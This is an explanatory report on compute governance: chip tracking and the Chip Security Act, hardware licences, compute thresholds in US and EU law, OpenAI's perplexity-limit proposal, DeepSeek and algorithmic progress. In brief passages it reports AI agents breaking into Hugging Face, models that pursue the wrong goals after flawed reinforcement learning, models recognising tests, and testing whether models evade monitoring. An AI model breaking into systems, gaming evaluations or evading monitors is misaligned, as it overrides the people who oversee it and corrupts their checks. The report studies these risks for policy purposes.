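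A successful location check proves only that a chip with the right key was within a certain distance at a certain moment. It does not show what the chip is computing or for whom. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would pass every time, so location checks cannot replace the rule on remote access. Someone who extracted a chip's key could also answer the check from somewhere other than the chip's location.

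If a chip does not reply, officials learn much less. It may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or disconnected from the internet. Someone would have to visit the site or demand an explanation. The checks would still save inspectors a lot of time, because they could look only for the chips that did not reply. If Megaspeed's chips had been subject to these checks, 50,000 missing replies would have been hard to overlook.

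### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and eight lawmakers from both parties introduced a version in the House. The act would require companies to be able to verify the location of advanced AI chips they export, and to tell the Commerce Department about credible signs of diversion. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a version of the text from that July, would accept several methods, including landmark servers, regular audits at the customer's site and, if an American company controlled the chips, that company's own certificates that none were missing. The certificates would be much easier to abuse, since they depend on the word of the company that has the chips.

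Chip companies objected from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, and another industry group called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a feasibility review first. In March 2026, the month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, the association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had gone further in private, according to Freedom Bunker's account of a report by the news site Semafor. Former congressional staff told Semafor that Nvidia had said in 2025 that the tracking would require entirely new technology and would still be easy to fool.

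Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a very different account in November 2026. He said Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they had never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

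Foster has an interest in the bill, but other evidence supports his view that tracking chips' location is feasible. Google was already tracking the location of its own AI chips in 2025, according to two people with knowledge of its operations cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that can show which country a chip is in. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use the tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It is much less certain how well the tool works against a customer who wants to cheat.

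So far the tool covers a little over 100,000 chips, about 1% of those Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there, but it has not said what happens to customers who fail the check, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Opponents of the bill also worry that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to the US government and buy from Huawei instead. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. The concern is reasonable in the long run, but Huawei cannot yet meet demand even in China, so customers elsewhere would struggle to switch.

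Another objection is that attackers could exploit the new features. Nvidia has warned in particular against kill switches, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely. The bill does not require one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, overstates this by saying that the bill forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring them.

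Some critics doubted the schedule because a major change to a chip's design takes two or three years, and the bill as introduced would have taken effect after 180 days. But James Petrie, a hardware security specialist, says Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key, so a software update might be enough. IAPS thinks this could take as little as six months. According to Infobae, CSET concluded in September 2026 that checks with landmark servers would also be the cheapest method the bill allows.

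The act is the chip-tracking measure that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to include in the annual defence bill. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the negotiators made few changes to it. If the act becomes law, it will help the US government find out that chips are missing, but will not let the government switch them off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify that it has a valid licence before connecting.

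### Chips that report or limit their own use

Foster's licence is a more ambitious hardware-enabled mechanism. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rated how ready each was. The table lists some of them.

| Mechanism | What it would provide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Which customers use how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
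| Inspections of data centres | A count of the chips at a site | Usable now |
| Location checks by signal delay | A limit on how far a chip is from a known place | Near-term |
| Chip registry | A record of each chip's owner from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Usage meter on the chip | A count of the operations a chip has performed | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Evidence of what a chip computed | Needs research and development |
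| Licences that expire | A chip that slows down or stops without permission | Needs research and development |
| Joint approval by several parties | A large training run that starts only if all of them agree | Speculative |

The methods that are ready mostly show where chips are and who uses them. A treaty between rivals would need reliable evidence of what the chips are doing, and Ansari finds that the tools for this are the least developed.

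**Usage reports.** An H100 already counts its own operations, data traffic and power use. Engineers added these counters to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through software, so a dishonest owner might falsify the results. One proposed alternative is a separate processor, in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, that monitors everything going in and out. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down, or built a working prototype of a usage meter that a regulator could rely on.

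Regulators may instead be able to detect AI training from outside the chip. Ansari describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic. However, researchers tested it on ordinary work and have not systematically tested it on training runs disguised as something else.

**Licences that expire.** In a design by Petrie, each chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a part that the chip needs to work. The blocks hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. A regulator can renew the allowance by sending a signed licence, and if it runs out, the chip stops working. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. In a milder version from the research organisation RAND, a chip without a valid licence would slow to 1% of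 its normal speed. Similarly, Intel already sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock.

A smuggled chip would lose most of its value under such a scheme, because it would stop working when its licence ran out. But few governments would want another country to have that power over their computers. Some proposals would require most or all of a group of governments to approve a licence, but nobody has worked out the details.

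In a method called proof of training, a developer would save copies of a model at regular intervals during training and record the data used between them. An inspector could then repeat the training for a few of these intervals and check that it produces the next saved copy. To stop the developer from leaving a training run out of the records, the chips would also store short digital fingerprints of the model they were working on. Inspectors would sample some chips and compare the fingerprints with the developer's records. These methods could in principle show what happened inside a data centre, which neither a satellite photograph nor a location check can do. But researchers have not yet developed a version that is secure and efficient enough for this purpose.

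Rival governments would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the rivals could design it together, or that each side could supply its own security processor and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. An international body would watch production and examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. With that sample, the chance of finding at least one of n compromised devices is 1 − 0.999^n. This is less than 10% for 100 compromised devices, 63% for 1,000, and almost 100% for the 29,000 that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need. Sampling would therefore make it very risky to tamper with enough chips for a large secret training run, but it would not protect well against the theft of a powerful model, which may require only one compromised device.

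Aarne and Petrie would also require a register of AI chips that lack the new hardware, including the millions already in use, since a country could otherwise stockpile them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a full set of these mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips in use to have them. If the companies began at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, Chinese fabs may be making large numbers of AI chips with Chinese machines, and only the Chinese government could require the mechanisms in those chips.

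## Laws triggered by the amount of computing used in training

The United States uses export controls to keep chips from certain buyers. Laws based on compute thresholds have so far been much less restrictive. A developer that trains a model with more than a set number of FLOP must report it to a government or the public and take some precautions, but no law forbids a model because of its size. These laws therefore use compute only to make AI development visible.

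### Four sets of rules and two thresholds

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the federal government if they were training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

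The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach from January 2027. Illinois has also passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

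| Rules | Training compute | Who must act | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Developers, and owners of very large clusters | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Developers that offer the model in the EU | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | In force |
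| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Developers, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold. Far fewer exceed 10^26 FLOP, and nobody outside the companies has a reliable list of them. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish surprised even well-informed people by disclosing that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.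 The FLOP figure includes the later stages of training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

Anthropic's largest models probably exceed 10^26 FLOP, so California's law would still apply to the company. But the duties that depend on a model's size would not apply to most of the models it released in 2026. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had already left one serious incident outside regulation, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

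### How to estimate training compute

A language model learns by predicting tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter (a number the model has learned) by another number and adds up the results, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4 more. This gives a simple formula:

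training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the EU's threshold but well below California's. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula.

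Someone who knows the hardware can instead estimate the computing used from the number of chips and the training time. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 chip-hours for the same model. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would have performed 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 16% more than the first method gives. That difference is small enough for a threshold that separates models by factors of ten.

Estimates for models whose developers publish neither set of numbers are much less reliable. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the discussion that backslashN started, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, which works out to 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the formula. After McCandlish's disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 7 × 10^25 FLOP. A single social media post by the developer moved a careful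 outsider's estimate from above California's threshold to below it.

Estimates based on hardware also depend on the bit length of the numbers the chips process. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum discussion, includes an estimate of the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 that assumes 100,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their peak. This gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips worked with 16-bit numbers, but 6 × 10^26 with 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast. US export rules adjust for bit length, but the training thresholds count operations without adjusting for it.

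### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler made the main case for these laws in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can easily calculate a model's training compute before training starts, because it has to plan how many chips it needs and for how long. It can't test what the model can do until the model exists. Compute also roughly tracks how much a developer spends, so a threshold spares small companies and most university researchers. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 2,900 H100 chips for 100 days, and those chips cost about $100 million at their launch price.

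Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They don't claim that compute measures danger, and they want regulators to decide on precautions only after evaluating what those models can do.

People who accept this role for compute still disagree about where to set the threshold. The amount of compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, therefore recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. In the US, Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

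David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would impose costs that large companies could bear more easily than smaller firms and independent developers could (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The worry applies to a startup with a few hundred million dollars, but hardly to independent developers, who cannot afford thousands of H100s for months. Lawmakers could exempt the startup by keeping a revenue test like California's.

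If compute is only a first filter, there is good reason to prefer the lower threshold. Missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one, because a regulator can clear a flagged model after a closer look but won't take that look at a model the filter missed.

### Does compute track danger?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that training compute is a poor guide to risk, because the relationship between the two is not stable and more compute does not always mean more risk (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). One of her examples is Falcon 180B (2023), which by the usual formula took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A year later, Llama 3 8B outperformed it with about a fifth of the compute, so a threshold set to catch Falcon 180B would have missed the better model.

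Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that governments regulate companies instead of models. The rules would cover any company that spent enough on AI research and development, regardless of how it trained any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that much of the risk comes from what a company does as a whole, including how it protects its models and uses them internally. McCandlish's disclosure strengthens their case, because a rule based on spending would have covered all of Anthropic's models in 2026. Both a spending rule and a compute threshold would miss a small company that developed a dangerous capability without spending much.

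Developers can also get more capability without crossing a threshold. Ansari lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

- fine-tuning, which means training an existing smaller model further
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- using much more compute than usual for inference

California and the EU partly account for compute used after a model's original training. California's SB 53 adds up the compute for that training and any fine-tuning by the developer, and the EU also counts cumulative compute. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, however, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Someone could give Llama 3.1 405B a dangerous skill by fine-tuning it with a tiny fraction of that amount.

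A larger gap is that none of the regimes Ansari compares imposes duties based on inference, the computing a model does when it is used. A model can use extra inference to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or to produce many answers and pick the best. Ansari suggests that with enough extra inference, a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24.

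A regulator would struggle to detect this inference, because generating a token takes only about 2 FLOP per active parameter. If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 million tokens to solve a single problem, it needs about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. In theory, one H100 could do this in under an hour and a half, although it would take longer in practice. Solving five million such problems would take as much compute as a training run at the EU's threshold.

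Defenders of thresholds can reply that heavy inference is expensive at scale, and that most people rent the chips from companies that keep records. Ansari found that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of 20 possible ways to monitor or control inference. However, none of the 20 would be adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and anyone with a downloaded model and their own chips can avoid a cloud company's monitoring. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but regulators need other rules for what happens after training.

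### OpenAI's proposal to measure prediction

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies track their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then test it on text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The average negative logarithm of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

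According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

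Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor their models better. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders backed the idea on 30 November. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date.

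Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity would still cover an equally good model if somebody found a way to train it with a tenth of the compute, because its perplexity would be the same. Pachocki thinks AI could bring about many such discoveries in pretraining as soon as 2027. For this reason, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity much better than compute alone, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

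Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also describes three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing well. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the scores that Kaplan compared, including a capability score, which is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

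| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140. OpenAI's figures also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the company's models improved greatly in that time.

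Kaplan also warns that the score would be easy to manipulate. At almost no cost, a developer could change its training so that the model predicts the test text slightly worse but is just as capable, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). For example, it might leave some computer code out of pretraining and add it later. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

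Pachocki had conceded some of this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which says that the measure misses the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning and is hard to compare between companies because they use different training data and test texts. OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out.

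Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what regulators worry about, but they are available later. A developer knows its compute before training and its loss during pretraining, but can test the finished model only at the end. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes good results harder to trust. Compute will therefore probably remain useful as an early warning even if governments adopt better measures for later stages.

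### What a regulator can check

Perplexity is even harder to observe from outside than compute, because a model can score better without using more electricity or chips. But governments do not observe training compute directly either. Ansari found that the American order and the EU's AI Act both relied on figures that developers reported, with no independent technical way to check them. The state laws also rely on developers' reports.

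The gap between public estimates suggests that a regulator would struggle to catch a false report, even though the amounts of computing are large. Two days before McCandlish's disclosure, EconoTimes reported that leading frontier models used about 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. The two figures may refer to different models, but nobody outside the companies could check either. The timing of training is just as hard to verify. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had postponed a training run by at least six weeks, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* noted that the company's own documents were the only evidence for both the original date and the new one.

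The executive order's rule on clusters came closest to making use of the visibility of hardware. It applied to clusters with a peak of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. Such a site would draw roughly 140 megawatts, which would make its existence hard to deny. But a developer needs only 29,000 H100s to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so it could have had to report a training run without having to report the cluster it used. If the threshold for training runs were 10^25 FLOP, 2,900 H100s would be enough to reach it in the same time.

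Self-reporting still has some value. Many employees at large companies know the true figures, and California protects those who report serious dangers. The companies also risk fines, and publicly traded ones can be sued if they mislead investors. These pressures probably work fairly well on an American company with a reputation to protect, but they would have little effect on a secret government project.

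California may soon do more of its own checking. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state's 2026 laws on AI auditors do not require any developer to undergo an audit. It also reports that in November, experts convened by the governor recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and use. Auditors inside a company could compare its reported compute with its chip records and training logs.

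A government that relies on documents, employees and auditors to learn about a company's training runs could learn about its research in the same way, including by reading its research plans and interviewing its scientists. The practical advantage of using compute in these laws is that a legislature can set a numerical threshold for who has to report. Dangerous research is much harder to define as clearly.

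## DeepSeek and the falling amount of computing that AI needs

Export controls and compute thresholds both become less effective when developers learn to get the same results with less compute. Many people first noticed this in January 2025 because of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. A month earlier, DeepSeek had released V3, a language model that came close to leading American ones on several tasks, and reported that training it cost less than $6 million. In January it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering. Nvidia's share price then fell by about 17%, as investors wondered whether AI companies would still need so many chips.

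### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 in 2,788,000 chip-hours on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first US export rules. At an estimated $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million.

The figures are plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To finish in the reported time, each chip had to run at about a third of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers, which is normal. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took about 11 times as much compute.

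But the $5.6 million covers only the final training run. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that DeepSeek had run hundreds of experiments before it. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that its servers cost $1.6 billion in total. It shares these chips with the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the controls. One of V3's innovations, a way to store a long conversation in much less memory, took a team several months to develop.

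These are outsiders' estimates, but even with half as many chips, DeepSeek would have been a well-equipped laboratory. DeepSeek also published its methods, so a competitor could copy them without repeating the experiments, at a cost closer to that of the final training run than to that of the whole programme.

### Did the chip controls fail?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers who can't get enough chips have to find more efficient methods. When China can also make leading chips, it will have both the chips and the more efficient methods.

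RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) replies that American companies also work constantly on efficiency, and that if scarcity produced better research, startups with few chips would lead the field. Scarcity also limits how many experiments researchers can run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the embargo on advanced chips as the company's main constraint.

DeepSeek-V3 is a poor test of the controls because it was trained on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The H800 has slower connections than the H100 but the same computing power. According to RAND, the Commerce Department realised its mistake about a month after the first rules appeared. If it had acted faster, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing power.

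In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3's low cost was no surprise. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling to a quarter each year. V3 was also somewhat weaker than American models from about a year earlier, which he thought should halve its cost again, to about an eighth of theirs. Anthropic spent a few tens of millions of dollars training one of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so V3's $5.6 million was roughly on trend. Amodei runs a competitor and wants stricter controls, but his argument doesn't depend on inside knowledge, since other estimates of the rate of decline are similar or higher.

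One of Amodei's other arguments now looks weak. He thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips but would find it hard to hide $10 billion worth. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. That many H100s would have cost about $22 billion at their launch price. Newer chips cost less for the same computing power, but the total was probably still around $10 billion or more.

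Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed, but none in the claim that leading AI no longer needs large numbers of advanced chips. That seems right, because companies with the most chips can also use efficient methods to train better models for the same money. DeepSeek's methods therefore did little to help China overtake the United States, but much more to undermine any plan to keep a particular capability, such as that of GPT-4, away from a country with few chips.

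### Training on another model's outputs

DeepSeek has since released V4. In the company's own testing, reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the strongest version matched the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, on many reasoning tests. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. Amodei had estimated that V3 was seven to ten months behind, so four years of export controls have not widened the gap.

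The United States has about five times as much AI compute as China. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, a fivefold advantage gives a lead of about 18 months, and if it falls to a tenth, about 8 months. These estimates are rough because no company puts its country's entire compute into one model, but they suggest that Chinese developers are catching up faster than their hardware alone would allow.

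Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, may partly explain why AI needs less computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3% as much compute to train. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek had used some data from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek itself used distillation to turn several smaller models into reasoning models with 800,000 training examples.

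On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people who know Chinese developers called it one of several reasons, and Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique.

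Chip controls do not stop distillation. To stop it, American companies would have to find out who their customers are and refuse some of them, which means controlling access to models. But a developer can distil only a model that somebody else has already trained. Distillation is therefore a serious problem for a country that wants to stay ahead of a rival, and a smaller one for a worldwide limit on new models, because there would be no stronger model to copy.

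### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The term "algorithmic progress" usually covers better data as well as better algorithms. If a new method needs a third of the compute the old one did to reach the same capability, its efficiency gain is 3. Researchers multiply a training run's compute by this gain to get its effective compute, so a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method is equivalent to one of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old method.

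One way to measure the gain is to find the models that reached a given level of capability with the least compute at each date, and see how fast that amount fell. Another is to fit an equation relating performance to compute and date, using data on many models. Ho and colleagues took the second approach in 2024 for language models released between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed in pretraining fell by about two-thirds each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on a common scale, used both approaches. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied the first to models from 2023 to 2025 and also counted gains from later stages of training.

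| Estimate | Compute falls each year by a factor of | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, equation | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Epoch AI essay, best guess for all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, median | 16 | Forecast for the next year: 20, from 2 to 200 |
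| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, weighted average | 60 | Same forecast |

The highest estimates are for catch-up, which is how quickly the computing needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Followers know that the goal is possible, can copy published methods and can distil the leader's model. Progress at the frontier, where better methods help the leader go further, may be slower. The rate of catch-up is what matters to a regulator who wants to keep an existing capability out of reach.

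All these estimates are shaky. At one level of capability, the data behind the figure of 60 imply that the compute needed fell by a factor of 30,000 in a year, because the trend line is fitted to only a few models. A reader commenting on the forum version objected that a method with such results cannot be reliable, and suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44, while the median stayed at 16. The reader also pointed out that developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests, and that newer models use more compute when they answer. Even so, the reader forecast that the compute needed for one score would fall about 13-fold within a year.

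The slower estimates also have problems. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and a later critic calculated that this could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. It adds that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so leading developers have used the efficiency gains to build better models.

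### A fixed limit over five years

Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, which 29,000 H100s could supply in 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. The table shows how much compute the same capability would need later, and how many H100s could supply that in 100 days.

| Years from now | Falls to half each year | Falls to a third each year | Falls to a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP (14,000 chips) | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP (9,600 chips) | 10^25 FLOP (2,900 chips) |
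| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP (3,600 chips) | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP (1,100 chips) | 10^23 FLOP (29 chips) |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP (900 chips) | 4 × 10^23 FLOP (120 chips) | 10^21 FLOP (one chip, in 29 days) |

At the middle rate, the developer needs only 15 servers after five years. They would cost about $4 million at the H100's launch price and draw less than 200 kilowatts, too little for satellites to detect. At the fastest rate, a single chip is enough. If requirements fell by a factor of 60 every year, then after five years one chip could produce the same capability in less than six minutes. That is hard to believe, so the highest estimates probably reflect a period of unusually fast catch-up that will not last.

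A government could keep lowering its limit as AI needs less computing. At the middle rate, though, a limit that starts at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 4 × 10^23 FLOP within five years, and would then apply to many university laboratories and small companies. Inspectors would have to visit many more sites, and most of the people they dealt with would pose no danger.

At some point the limit would have to cover equipment that people own at home. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. It would take about four and a half years at the fastest rate in the table, nine at the middle rate and fifteen at the slowest before a single H100 could train the example model within 100 days. Gaming cards are slower than an H100, so they would reach that point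 later.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett notes that developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model that then runs on a few. Patel and colleagues report that models as good as GPT-3, which took a supercomputer to train, can run on a laptop. If somebody publishes a dangerous model, a limit on large training runs won't stop other people from running it.

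### How much compute it takes to discover a better method

Because researchers need chips for their experiments, a limit on hardware might slow algorithmic progress too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to find out how large this effect would be. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of more advanced AI.

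Barnett listed 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including ones carried over from earlier versions. For each, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments for the Transformer, for example, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and a single H100 could repeat them in a little over a day.

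About half of the improvements used less hardware than eight H100s, and about half used less total compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which required about 10^21 FLOP. A cap at either level would have ruled out only about half of them. A quarter of the improvements took almost no FLOP, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and so need no full training run to test. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a large model over many chips, took hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

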